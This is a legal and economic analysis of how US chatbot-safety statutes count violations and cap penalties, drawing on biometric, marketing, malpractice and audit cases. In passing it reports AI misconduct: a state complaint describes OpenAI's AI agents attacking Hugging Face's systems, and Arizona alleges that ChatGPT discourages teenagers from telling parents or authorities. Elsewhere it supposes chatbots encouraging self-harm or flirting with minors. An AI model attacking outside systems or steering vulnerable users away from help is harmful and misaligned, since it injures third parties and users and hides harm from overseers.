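In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for Cothron by four votes to three, holding that a separate claim arises each time a company scans or transmits the data, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). White Castle had estimated that claims from up to 9,500 workers could cost it more than $17 billion, McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update* reports. At $1,000 per violation, that is about 1,800 violations per worker. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the majority conceded that damages could run into billions, but it left trial courts free to award less and suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

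White Castle agreed to pay $9,394,440 for 9,705 workers under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. That was about one eighteen-hundredth of the company's own $17 billion estimate. Cothron had won the dispute over how to count violations, but the settlement came to $968 per worker, slightly less than the damages for one negligent violation. Lawyers could take up to 37.5% of the settlement.

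The legislature then wrote that result into law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, which took effect in August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's fingerprint by the same method commits "a single violation", with "at most, one recovery". Repeated disclosure to the same recipient also counts once. A worker might still recover twice, once for collection and once for disclosure. For 9,500 workers and one outside recipient, the possible total falls from $17 billion to between $9.5 million and $95 million.

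Lawyers continued to dispute whether the amendment applied to cases filed before it. Reginald Clay alleged about 1,500 scans at the railway company Union Pacific, which Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* translates into $7.5 million for one plaintiff. Three federal trial judges had refused to apply the amendment to earlier cases. In February 2026 an appeal judge remarked that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change" (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity*).

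The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Illinois, reversed the trial judges in April. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages, not the conduct the law forbids, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Clay's maximum claim for those scans therefore fell from $7.5 million to $5,000, though the amount per violation stayed the same. Hutchinson's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* describes the ruling as a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would hold, so that court could still decide otherwise.

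### Communications in California, teenagers in New Mexico

California courts have counted individual communications as violations. The state sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. According to the appeal ruling (McConnell, 2022), the trial court counted 153,351 violations of one consumer law and 121,844 of another, and it counted many communications under both. It set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, for a total of nearly $344 million, most of which the appeal court upheld.

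The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* that where advertising is a process, courts should count the consumers it reached rather than each communication. The company itself objected to counting every one-to-one conversation between a sales representative and a doctor.

In *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, the California Court of Appeal upheld the penalties for written material because the trial judge had catalogued in a 23-page appendix how each item was likely to deceive. It struck out the penalties for sales visits, meals and health fairs because nobody had shown what the company's representatives said there. The state had argued that the representatives all received the same training, but the court answered that training reveals little about what someone says in a particular conversation months or years later. The ruling reduced the total penalty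 to $302,037,500.

A state that wants to count a chatbot's messages would probably face the same demand for proof. Transcripts would establish what the chatbot wrote to each teenager, but evidence that the developer trained or instructed it to flirt would not. Most chatbot conversations leave a transcript, so message counts are easier to prove for chatbots than for sales representatives, as long as the operator has kept the transcripts. Unfortunately, requiring this proof also gives operators a reason to delete transcripts early.

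A New Mexico jury counted violations by person in the state's case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The state sued in December 2023, accusing Meta of misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young users. According to the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

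KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reported that the state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on 207,800 monthly teenage users and two legal claims. The jury accepted 37,500 users on each claim. Juror Linda Payton told reporters that the number of teenagers was a compromise but that she thought each child was worth the maximum, according to Newsday (2026). The jurors therefore bargained over the count, and the lower count cut the state's request by more than four-fifths.

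Meta said it would appeal the $375 million verdict. In August the judge found that its platforms were a public nuisance and added $567 million for youth mental health programmes, bringing the total to $942 million (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). Only the $375 million depended on the number of violations.

Counting violations by person suited the New Mexico claim, because a company that misleads someone about a product's safety has usually done so by the time that person signs up. This method works much less well when a chatbot spends months encouraging one teenager to self-harm, because all of those messages would count as one violation.

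### How many violations a large chatbot might commit

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, that is about 1.2 million people a week. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model's replies met OpenAI's own standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

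The table applies these figures to an invented state with a million weekly users and assumes that each user at risk has one such conversation a week. The high case uses the 9% failure rate from OpenAI's test. OpenAI chose hard conversations for that test, so the rate is probably too high for ordinary use. The low case therefore assumes a tenth of that rate.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year with signs of suicidal planning | 78,000 | 78,000 |
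| Share with a poor response | 0.9% | 9% |
| Conversations with a poor response | 702 | 7,020 |
| Share of those that break the law (a guess) | 10% | 10% |
| Conversations in breach | 70 | 702 |
| Total at $1,000 per conversation | $70,000 | $702,000 |
| Total at $1,000 per message, 20 messages each | $1.4m | $14m |
| Total at $25,000 per message, 20 messages each | $35m | $351m |

The 10% is the weakest number in the table because a poor response by OpenAI's standard is not necessarily a legal breach. A reply could fall short and still give the hotline number that a statute requires. If the law requires only a protocol and reasonable efforts, a court might find no breach in any of the 7,020 conversations, whereas under a state law that banned the output itself, most of them might be violations.

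The estimate leaves out sexual conversations with minors, missed notices and false claims to be human, any of which could be more common. It also assumes that the law covers the chatbot. Oregon's act applies to systems that simulate a relationship, remember past conversations and ask unprompted emotional questions, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does not meet that definition. The failure rates describe models from 2025, and current ones may do better or worse.

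Despite this uncertainty, the unit has a large effect. In either column, counting messages instead of conversations raises the total twentyfold, whereas moving from the low to the high failure rate raises it tenfold. An operator trying to forecast its penalties would learn more from a court ruling on the unit than from a precise measurement of its chatbot's failure rate.

### Constitutional limits

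Some of these totals are larger than an American court would let stand. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that limit has bound the states as well as the federal government. It covers money that a government takes as punishment, such as the civil penalties in Idaho or New York. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a fine is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. It applied that test to a traveller who failed to declare $357,144 of lawful money he was taking out of the country, and ruled that the government could not keep all of it.

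Oregon's statutory damages go to private claimants, so they are limited instead by the guarantee of due process. In the Ninth Circuit's *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a marketing company had made 1,850,440 automated phone calls that broke a federal law. At $500 per call, it owed $925,220,000. The company accepted that $500 was fair for one call and objected only to the total.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that a total award can be unconstitutional even when the amount for each violation is constitutional. It relied on a 1919 Supreme Court case about railway fares, which allows courts to strike down an award that is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". Judges must weigh the size of the award against the importance of the law, the number of opportunities to break it and the need to deter violations. The Ninth Circuit expected such limits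 to apply only in extreme cases, but said the concern is greater when a company is liable without fault and the claimants cannot quantify their losses.

The appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether $925 million was too much. Klotz (2024) reported in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* that a later ruling avoided that question. Another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had already upheld a reduction in *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), also about automated calls. The cut from $500 to $10 per call lowered the total from $1.6 billion to $32 million.

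Courts disagree about whether to test if the total fine is proportionate. In 2019 the Colorado Supreme Court considered $841,200 in daily fines against a motel owner that had gone years without workers' compensation insurance. It held that courts should test whether each day's fine was proportionate to that day's offence, not whether the total was. Under that approach, many modest penalties could be upheld however large their total.

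So far, we can only guess how judges would treat chatbots. Thousands of missed disclosure notices resemble unwanted phone calls in that each violation causes little provable harm, so a court might well reduce a nine-figure total. The same total would be easier to defend if a chatbot had encouraged children to harm themselves, which is far more serious than a nuisance call. In either case, nobody can say in advance how large a penalty the constitution would allow, so the limit might stop the largest penalties but does little to help an operator plan a budget.

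### How the unit changes the operator's choice

The argument for counting by message is that each further bad message adds to the penalty. Suppose the operator could build a monitor that ends the flirtatious conversation after the third bad message instead of the twentieth. The monitor would cut the penalty from $20,000 to $3,000 under a count by message, but it would save nothing under a count by session or user, because the first bad message triggers the only penalty. Counting by user also gives the operator no reason to protect somebody its chatbot has already harmed, who may be the person in most danger.

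A finer count can also make up for weak enforcement. A state that penalises only one bad conversation in 20 must charge 20 times the harm for the average penalty to match the harm. If a conversation does $1,000 of harm and contains 20 bad messages, a penalty of $1,000 per message happens to give the required $20,000.

The match is a coincidence, though, and it breaks down if enforcement improves. The invented operator's chatbot fails 20,000 times a year before any safety spending, and each failure is a conversation with 20 bad messages. If the state penalises every failure at $1,000 per conversation, the operator spends $3.47 million on safety and leaves 4,472 failures. At $1,000 per message, it spends $19 million and leaves 1,000. The extra $15.5 million prevents about $3.5 million of harm.

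Under the message count, the operator also owes $20 million in penalties for the failures that remain, so safety and penalties cost it $39 million a year, compared with $7.9 million under the conversation count. If the chatbot earned $15 million before these costs, the operator would keep it running under the conversation count but shut it down under the message count. Users would then lose a product whose benefits, at least measured in market terms, exceeded its harm.

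Companies do withdraw products to avoid this kind of liability. Sony has kept its robot dog, Aibo, off sale in Illinois, where the biometric law covers the dog's face recognition. A company can comply with that law fairly easily by asking for consent once, but a chatbot operator has no equivalent step, because its classifiers will always miss some cases. An operator facing $20,000 per missed conversation might set its classifier to interrupt anyone who sounds unhappy, or might ban the subject of suicide altogether.

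Withdrawing a feature can also hurt users. Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a consumer group's draft for legislators, would ban chatbots from simulating relationships with minors. But it warns that abrupt changes have triggered mental health crises in emotionally dependent users, and it recommends a gradual transition. A penalty that grows with every message instead gives an operator an incentive to switch the feature off overnight.

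All of this assumes that operators expect to pay the full count, but the White Castle settlement suggests that a well-advised company might not. If a large operator expects any case to end at about one violation per person, counting by message adds little to its expected penalty, even if the statute seems to allow more. A start-up with less experience of litigation may take the theoretical maximum seriously and leave the market, so an undefined unit can deter the wrong companies. It also gives whoever brings the case strong leverage in settlement talks, even if the case is weak, because a prosecutor can plausibly allege either $1,000 or $1.2 million for the same month of conversations.

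Operators can also game some units. An operator could reduce its message count by having its chatbot write fewer, longer replies. Voice conversations have no obvious messages to count. If the law counts sessions, a thread that never closes could count as just one. Days and users are harder to manipulate, although some people have several accounts.

Georgia counts violations by user and day, which avoids many of these problems. Each further day of harm to the same person costs the operator up to another $10,000, so the operator gains by ending the harm early, and the total for one user cannot exceed $3.65 million in a year. The operator still gains nothing by stopping at the third message of the day instead of the twentieth. Public Citizen's draft offers private claimants $100 to $750 "per user per incident", which would put the month of 60 conversations at $6,000 to $45,000 if each conversation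 is one incident. But the draft does not define "incident", and the separate penalties that the state would collect still apply "for each violation".

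## What a total cap does, and the evidence from capped damages

An operator in Idaho, Iowa or Nebraska owes at most $500,000 in civil penalties, however a court counts violations. At $1,000 per violation, it reaches that cap with its 500th violation, and further violations add nothing to the penalty.

Suppose one such law covers all 20,000 of the invented operator's failures in a year. That is about 55 a day, so the operator reaches the cap on 10 January, and the rest of the year's failures add nothing to its penalty. It could stay under the cap only by cutting failures below 500, which would take $39 million of safety spending. Even if the state is certain to catch it, it is cheaper for the operator to pay the $500,000 and spend nothing on safety. Without the cap, it would spend $3.47 million on safety and leave 4,472 failures. The cap saves the operator $7.4 million a year and exposes users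 to another $15.5 million of harm.

Once an operator has reached the cap, civil penalties also stop giving it a reason to avoid a worse violation, just as a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim if murder adds nothing to the sentence. Economists call the incentive to avoid the worse offence marginal deterrence, a term associated with George Stigler's 1970 work on law enforcement. An operator that reaches the cap by leaving out 500 disclosure notices owes no further civil penalty if its chatbot then talks to a child about sex.

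### How high a cap would have to be

A cap leaves the incentive intact only if it is high enough. Let C be the cap, and suppose that the state brings one case covering the whole year's failures with probability p, and otherwise brings none. An operator that spends nothing and expects to hit the cap faces a cost of p × C. It will choose its uncapped plan instead only if

p × C ≥ s* + p × F × N(s*)

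where s* is what it would spend on safety if there were no cap. The right-hand side is that spending plus the expected penalty for the failures that remain.

| Penalty per failure (F) | Probability of a case (p) | Cost of the best uncapped plan | Lowest cap that preserves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | $7.94m | $7.94m |
| $1,000 | 0.1 | $1.83m | $18.3m |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | $7.94m | $79.4m |

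Even with perfect enforcement, the cap would have to be about 16 times as high as Idaho's. With weak enforcement it would have to be higher still, because a legislature that raises the penalty to make up for a low p has to raise the cap too.

The cap's effect is abrupt. If enforcement is certain and the penalty is $1,000, an $8 million cap changes nothing, but a $5 million cap produces no more safety spending than a $500,000 cap. Real companies would probably respond more gradually, since they don't know exactly how many violations a court would find.

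The $79.4 million figure also depends on the state suing over all the failures at once. If the state had a separate 10% chance of catching each failure, the operator would almost certainly pay for about a tenth of them, and a cap of $7.94 million would be enough. A single large case seems more realistic for chatbots, because an attorney general who sues can demand the operator's records.

A simpler test requires no information about the chatbot. An operator never gains by spending more than p × C, the chance of a case times the cap, to avoid a capped penalty. With a $500,000 cap and a 10% chance of a case each year, that limit is $50,000 a year, less than the cost of one engineer.

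### Raising the penalty under the same cap

A legislature that wants to look tougher may raise the penalty per violation without raising the total cap. Firms then reach the cap after fewer violations. With a $500,000 cap, that takes 50 violations at $10,000 each but only 20 at $25,000.

It can even remove an incentive that worked before. Suppose a small operator commits 400 violations a year and could prevent 300 of them for $200,000. The state penalises every violation, up to a total of $500,000.

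| Penalty per violation | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of acting (measure plus penalties) | Does the operator act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| $2,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| $5,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | No |
| $10,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | No |

When the penalty exceeds $3,000 per violation, the operator drops the measure, because penalties for the 100 violations it cannot prevent bring it so close to the cap that the measure would save less than it costs. Georgia's senators avoided this problem by removing their cap before they raised the maximum penalty tenfold.

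For the same reason, a cap is a poor remedy for penalties that are too high. When a court counts violations by message, the larger invented operator's best plan costs $39 million a year. A legislature worried that this would drive the operator out of business might cap penalties at $10 million. The operator would then pay the $10 million and spend nothing on safety. The cap would eliminate deterrence, whereas a lower penalty per conversation could produce the right amount.

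### An economic defence of caps

If the right penalty is the harm divided by the probability of paying, a cap can only make the penalty too low, and Polinsky and Shavell have criticised caps on that ground. Craswell (1999) argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that caps are not always a mistake. The formula assumes that a company's chance of punishment stays the same however carefully it behaves. But prosecutors tend to pursue the worst offenders, so a company that improves also becomes less likely to pay.

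Craswell gives the example of a firm with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. A precaution would reduce the damage to $5 million, so it is worth $10,000 to society. If the firm has a 25% chance of punishment whether or not it takes the precaution, the law must multiply damages by four to make the precaution worth $10,000 to the firm. But if the precaution also lowers the chance of punishment to 20%, doubling the damages is enough, because the precaution then cuts the firm's expected liability from $30,000 to $20,000. A multiplier of four would push the firm to spend too much.

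A cap lowers the average award, so it could move an excessive penalty in the right direction. Craswell adds that this does not make any particular cap a good idea, because the right adjustment is hard to calculate.

The argument only slightly strengthens the case for a $500,000 cap. Once an operator is well past the cap, its penalty is fixed, so it gains from better behaviour only if that makes a lawsuit less likely. Suppose the invented operator could cut its chance of a lawsuit from 90% to 5% by spending $400,000. It would do so because it would save $425,000 in expected penalties, but 14,286 of its 20,000 failures would remain. An attorney general could not get it to spend more than $500,000 this way, however well the office chose its targets.

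### Where a low cap can still work

A $500,000 cap matters little to an operator with few violations. The small operator's 400 violations, at $1,000 each, total $400,000, which is below the cap, so it buys the safety measure as it would without a cap.

Even under a cap, a large company can still have reason to take cheap measures. Suppose an operator's only violations are 5,000 missing disclosure notices, which a $20,000 banner would fix. If penalties are capped at $500,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 10%, the banner saves the operator $50,000 in expected penalties, so it adds the banner. But if the chatbot also commits 3,000 violations of other kinds, the operator would owe the full $500,000 in a lawsuit with or without the banner, so it no longer has a reason to add one.

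Under a cap, a duty to take reasonable measures works better than a penalty for every failure, because an operator that meets the standard owes nothing. It will comply as long as compliance costs less than p × C, the cap multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. That amount may cover a hotline referral or a written crisis protocol, but probably not a team of moderators.

Actual damages, which the three states' caps do not limit, can restore some of the lost incentive. If Idaho could prove a tenth of the harm the invented operator causes, spending nothing on safety would leave the operator owing $2 million. It would instead spend $0.41 million, the same as it would with a one-in-ten chance of paying an uncapped $1,000 penalty. But proving losses for thousands of users is much harder than counting violations.

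An amendment before the South Dakota Legislature in 2026 used the same two sums as Idaho's law, but its cap also covered actual damages. An operator that caused $3 million in proven losses would owe $500,000 under the amendment and $3 million under Idaho's law.

A court can also issue an injunction, which has no dollar limit. If the court ordered the invented operator to take the precautions that the operator would have taken without a cap, compliance would cost $3.47 million a year. But the operator saves that amount every year until the court issues the order, which weakens the threat.

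The Idaho Legislature limited penalties to $500,000 "per operator" without naming a period, so it is unclear how often an operator can reach the cap. If the limit covers an operator's lifetime, an operator that has paid it once faces no further civil penalties in Idaho. If the limit applies separately to each lawsuit, the attorney general could sue again over later violations, but it would take 16 successful suits a year to restore the invented operator's incentive.

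Penalty caps add up across states, so several states together can achieve what one can't. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion-bot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. But even if all twelve had Idaho's penalty clause and the invented operator's failures were spread evenly among them, the combined cap would be $6 million, less than the $7.94 million needed.

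However, most large operators face a mixture of rules, and New York, California, Georgia and Oregon have no cap. In California, private claimants can also recover their attorney's fees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. An operator that offers one version of its chatbot nationwide will design it with those states in mind, which will also benefit users in Idaho. Those users may not benefit if the operator can easily switch safeguards on and off by state.

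The cap's effect also depends on the size of the state. About 0.6% of Americans live in Idaho, so an operator with 20,000 failures spread across the country would have about 120 there. At $1,000 per conversation, it would owe $120,000, well under the cap. The cap would reduce what an operator owed only if the operator was very large, with more than about 80,000 failures nationwide, or if the court counted messages instead of conversations, in which case 120 conversations could contain 2,400 violations.

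### Why legislators adopt caps

The usual arguments for a cap are that it makes costs predictable and stops one bad case from destroying a business. California's 1975 cap on malpractice damages is an early example. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that legislators feared lawsuits and rising insurance premiums would drive doctors into retirement and lead those who stayed to order needless tests. In Iowa, where one couple won nearly $98 million over a botched delivery, a lobbyist for physicians warned that such a judgment could put a facility out of business, IPM Newsroom reported.

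A start-up with a chatbot could make the same complaint, especially while nobody knows how courts will count violations. But a flat cap is a poor way to protect small companies. At $1,000 per violation, it saves nothing for a start-up with 300 violations and $19.5 million for a company with 20,000. A cap set as a share of turnover would protect small companies better. Legislators could also make penalties more predictable by defining what counts as a violation, and each additional violation would still carry some penalty.

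Flat caps also lose value over time. California set its limit at $250,000 and did not adjust it for inflation. Needleman calculates that by the end of 2021 the limit would have had to be $1.257 million to keep its original purchasing power. At that rate of inflation, a $500,000 cap loses half its value in about 20 years. Idaho's law does not adjust for inflation either, and a successful AI company's revenue can grow far faster than prices.

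### Capped damages in medicine

The most extensive evidence on how caps affect safety comes from medical malpractice. Many American states cap noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for pain and suffering rather than for medical bills and lost wages. These damages make up over half of a typical malpractice award (Frakes and Jena, 2015, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*), so a cap can substantially reduce what a careless doctor's insurer pays.

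Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that hospital patients suffered more preventable injuries after states adopted caps on damages. They compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 states that did not, using data from 1999 to 2010. They measured safety with 22 patient safety indicators, which use hospital records to track complications and other adverse events.

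The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the five states that adopted caps with the change elsewhere over the same years. If adverse events rose by 20% in those five states and by 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the caps would be roughly 15 percentage points. This method removes the effect of nationwide changes, such as new surgical techniques, but not of other changes that occurred only in the five states.

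The size of the effect varied between drafts. A 2015 review in the online law journal Jotwell gives an increase of 10% to 15%. Needleman, using a 2020 draft, reports a 16% increase in adverse events and a 31% fall in malpractice payouts per physician. The published article supports the direction of the effect, but its findings are narrower than the 16% figure suggests. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) summarises them as more non-fatal safety incidents and no detectable change in deaths after hospitalisation.

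For comparison, the invented operator would respond to a 31% cut in its expected penalty by allowing 20% more failures. The example was built for easy arithmetic, so the similarity between 20% and 16% is no evidence for the formula. The comparison does show that a 16% rise would be a strong response from doctors, who rarely pay malpractice awards themselves.

Frakes and Jena found that damages caps had little or no effect on the quality of care. They also compared states before and after the states adopted caps, using hospital records from 1977 to 2005. None of their four main measures of poor care rose noticeably. They then examined a different reform. Courts judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, and about 16 states switched the benchmark from local to national custom. Where local care had been below average, this raised the standard doctors had to meet.

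| Measure of poor care | Change after a cap | Largest rise the data allow | Change after a higher standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | −3.8% | +2.1% | −10% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | −3.5% | +1.2% | −35% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −4.9% | +4.5% | −30% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −0.8% | +5.7% | −42% |

The third column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. All figures come from the version of the analysis with the most controls. In the last column, the results for deaths and for injuries to mothers could be due to chance, while the other two are large and statistically significant. Where local care had been above average, the national benchmark arguably permitted worse care, but doctors mostly did not lower their standards.

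Frakes and Jena compare a higher standard to a lower speed limit, and a cap to a smaller speeding fine. They offer two reasons why caps might matter so little. First, insurers usually pay the award and don't raise an individual doctor's premium after a claim. Second, if the law only requires doctors to do what their colleagues already do, most will keep doing it whatever the penalty.

### Why the studies disagree

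The two studies measured different things. Zabinski and Black found no rise in deaths, which fits Frakes and Jena's result for their own mortality measure. Frakes and Jena left out indicators based on surgery because a cap might change which patients doctors agree to operate on. If surgeons accept riskier patients once they have less to fear from lawsuits, complications will rise even if the surgeons are just as careful. That could account for some of the increase in Zabinski and Black's study.

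Timing may also matter. Frakes and Jena's records end in 2005, just as the last of the five states adopted its cap. According to the Jotwell review, Zabinski and Black found that safety declined gradually, so a study that looks only at the first year or two after a cap could miss the decline. Zabinski and Black also had much more data, which helps when the events are rare. But five states are a small group to generalise from, and billing records miss many injuries.

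Reviews of the wider literature mostly find no clear harm from caps. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and concluded that most found no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care. Needleman objects that a statistically insignificant result may only mean the study was too small, and says that in all but one of the studies the estimates pointed towards worse care when liability fell. Saks and Landsman (2022), in *Does Malpractice Liability Promote Patient Safety?*, likewise argue that methodological problems make a safety effect hard to detect even if it exists.

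In the most recent review, Courtemanche and Garuccio cover more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms and conclude that caps on noneconomic damages generally do not harm patients. Outside obstetrics, they list two studies that found fewer accidental deaths, several that found no change, and two that found worse outcomes. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, funded the review. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that few of the studies correct for a recently discovered bias in comparisons of states that adopt a law in different years.

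Evidence from car accidents is mixed too. Some places have replaced lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance, which reduces what a careless driver has to pay. According to Jotwell, some researchers found a marked rise in deaths after New Zealand and Quebec made this change, while others found no effect in American states.

Caps on malpractice damages probably cause at most a modest increase in non-fatal injuries. The 16% estimate comes from a study with a strong design, but it is at the high end of the published estimates, and most studies find effects too small to detect.

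### From doctors to chatbot operators

These studies probably understate how much a total cap changes an operator's incentives. A malpractice cap usually limits one part of the damages in each case, so a hospital still pays for every additional patient it injures. The studies therefore show what happens when the amount paid for a mistake falls by perhaps a third. Idaho's cap covers all of an operator's violations together, so a large operator that has reached the cap pays no additional penalty for another violation.

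Military medicine comes closer to that situation. Doctors who treat active-duty patients on American bases are immune from malpractice suits. Frakes and Gruber, whose work Courtemanche and Garuccio review, found that this immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and hospital spending but had no detectable effect on the health outcomes of births. Evidently, liability can be removed without an obvious decline in safety, at least where people have other strong reasons to be careful, as doctors do with their professional ethics and licences. A companion chatbot company has a reputation to protect, but it may also earn more when a lonely user keeps talking.

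Insurance is another difference. The size of an award barely affects a doctor whose insurer pays it and whose premium is fixed, so a cap changes little. An operator that pays its own penalties has more reason to respond to a high penalty and more to gain from a cap.

The finding about standards is more encouraging for the capped states. If a clear, demanding standard can improve care even when the size of awards has little effect, the duties in a chatbot law might improve safeguards despite its low cap. Iowa's disclosure rule for minors specifies exactly what an operator must do. A duty to take "reasonable measures" could work less well, because a court may judge those measures by what other operators already do, and the standard would then be low if the industry's safeguards were weak.

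Caps can also reduce the number of lawsuits. One study cited by Frakes and Jena found that malpractice claims fell by about 29% after states adopted caps, presumably because lawyers who work for a share of the award turned down cases that were no longer profitable. An attorney general does not take a share, but a small office might still hesitate to spend $1 million suing a well-funded AI company when it can collect at most $500,000 in penalties. The cap would then lower the company's chance of paying a penalty as well as the amount.

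## The chance of being caught and how long it takes

An operator weights any penalty by the chance of having to pay it. The operator pays for a chatbot failure only if somebody notices it, somebody reports it, the logs contain enough evidence to prove it, the attorney general pursues it and the case ends in a penalty. The chance of paying is the product of the chances of these five steps, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

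### A worked estimate

Suppose the invented operator's 20,000 failures a year are spread over 20 million conversations. The percentages in the table are guesses, since nobody has measured them for chatbots.

| Step | Assumed chance | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody who might object notices the failure | 2% | 400 failures |
| That person reports it to the state | 5% | 20 complaints |
| The logs prove the violations | 80% | 80% chance |
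| The attorney general pursues a case | 25% | 20% chance |
| The case ends in a penalty | 50% | 10% chance |

If the state penalises only the 20 failures that people complained about, an average failure has a 0.01% chance of costing the operator anything, so a $1,000 penalty costs an average of ten cents per failure. If the complaints lead the attorney general to demand the operator's records and penalise the whole year's failures, each failure has a 10% chance of being penalised, including the 19,980 that nobody reported. The first two steps barely affect the chance in this second case, because an operator this large is almost certain to attract at least one complaint.

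They matter more for a small operator. With 400 failures a year and the same reporting rate, it has only a 33% chance of receiving any complaint, so its chance of a penalty falls to 3.3%. Even that estimate is high, because it assumes the attorney general is as likely to act on one complaint as on 20.

Errors in the guesses also multiply. If each of the last three chances were half as high, the large operator's chance of paying would be 1.25%. A $1,000 penalty would then have an expected value of $12.50, well below the $50 at which this operator starts spending on safety.

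The chance of being caught also varies widely around the average, depending on the failure. After a suicide, the family may search the person's phone and find the conversation. Hardly anyone would complain about a missing disclosure notice, but an investigator with a test account could discover the omission in an afternoon. If a chatbot flirts with a lonely 15-year-old for months, the family and investigators may never find out.

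### Noticing and reporting failures

Most chatbot failures have only one witness, who may be a child, in distress, or attached to the chatbot. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If that is true, the behaviour both harms teenagers and makes the harm harder to discover.

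Operators don't always notice their own failures either. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A teenager talking to a chatbot at night has no equivalent of the engineers who were watching Hugging Face's systems.

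Much of the reporting of harm has so far come through private lawsuits. Several states began investigating the companion chatbot company Character.AI after a family sued it in 2024 over a child's death, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's petition against OpenAI cites suits by parents whose children died. A law that bars private claims therefore removes one route to a penalty and may also weaken enforcement by attorneys general, who learn about harm from private cases.

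Annual reports give regulators only limited help in finding failures. From July 2027, California operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols, and the office will publish the information, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. But referral counts leave out the cases a safeguard missed. An operator whose classifier misses most suicidal users will report few referrals, which could be mistaken for a sign that few of its users are at risk. The counts become useful when somebody compares similar companies, since an operator with a tenth of its rivals' referrals per user may be missing many cases. New York's 2025 companion law requires no reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

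### Independent audits

Auditors can find failures without waiting for a complaint. One in every 1,000 of the invented operator's conversations contains a failure, so an auditor who reads 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a failure occurred once in a million conversations, the auditor would need to read about three million for the same chance. Targeted searches, or testers who pose as at-risk users, are therefore better suited to finding rare failures than random audits are.

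California's new audit requirement has a weak point if operators choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*, tested that arrangement in a two-year experiment in Gujarat. When plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

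Audits on a known schedule are also easy to prepare for. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study parts of the United States where air monitors ran only one day in six, and found that the air was dirtier on the days when the monitors were off. A chatbot operator could likewise run a stricter classifier during audit week, though this wouldn't help if auditors drew their sample from older logs.

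### Keeping the logs

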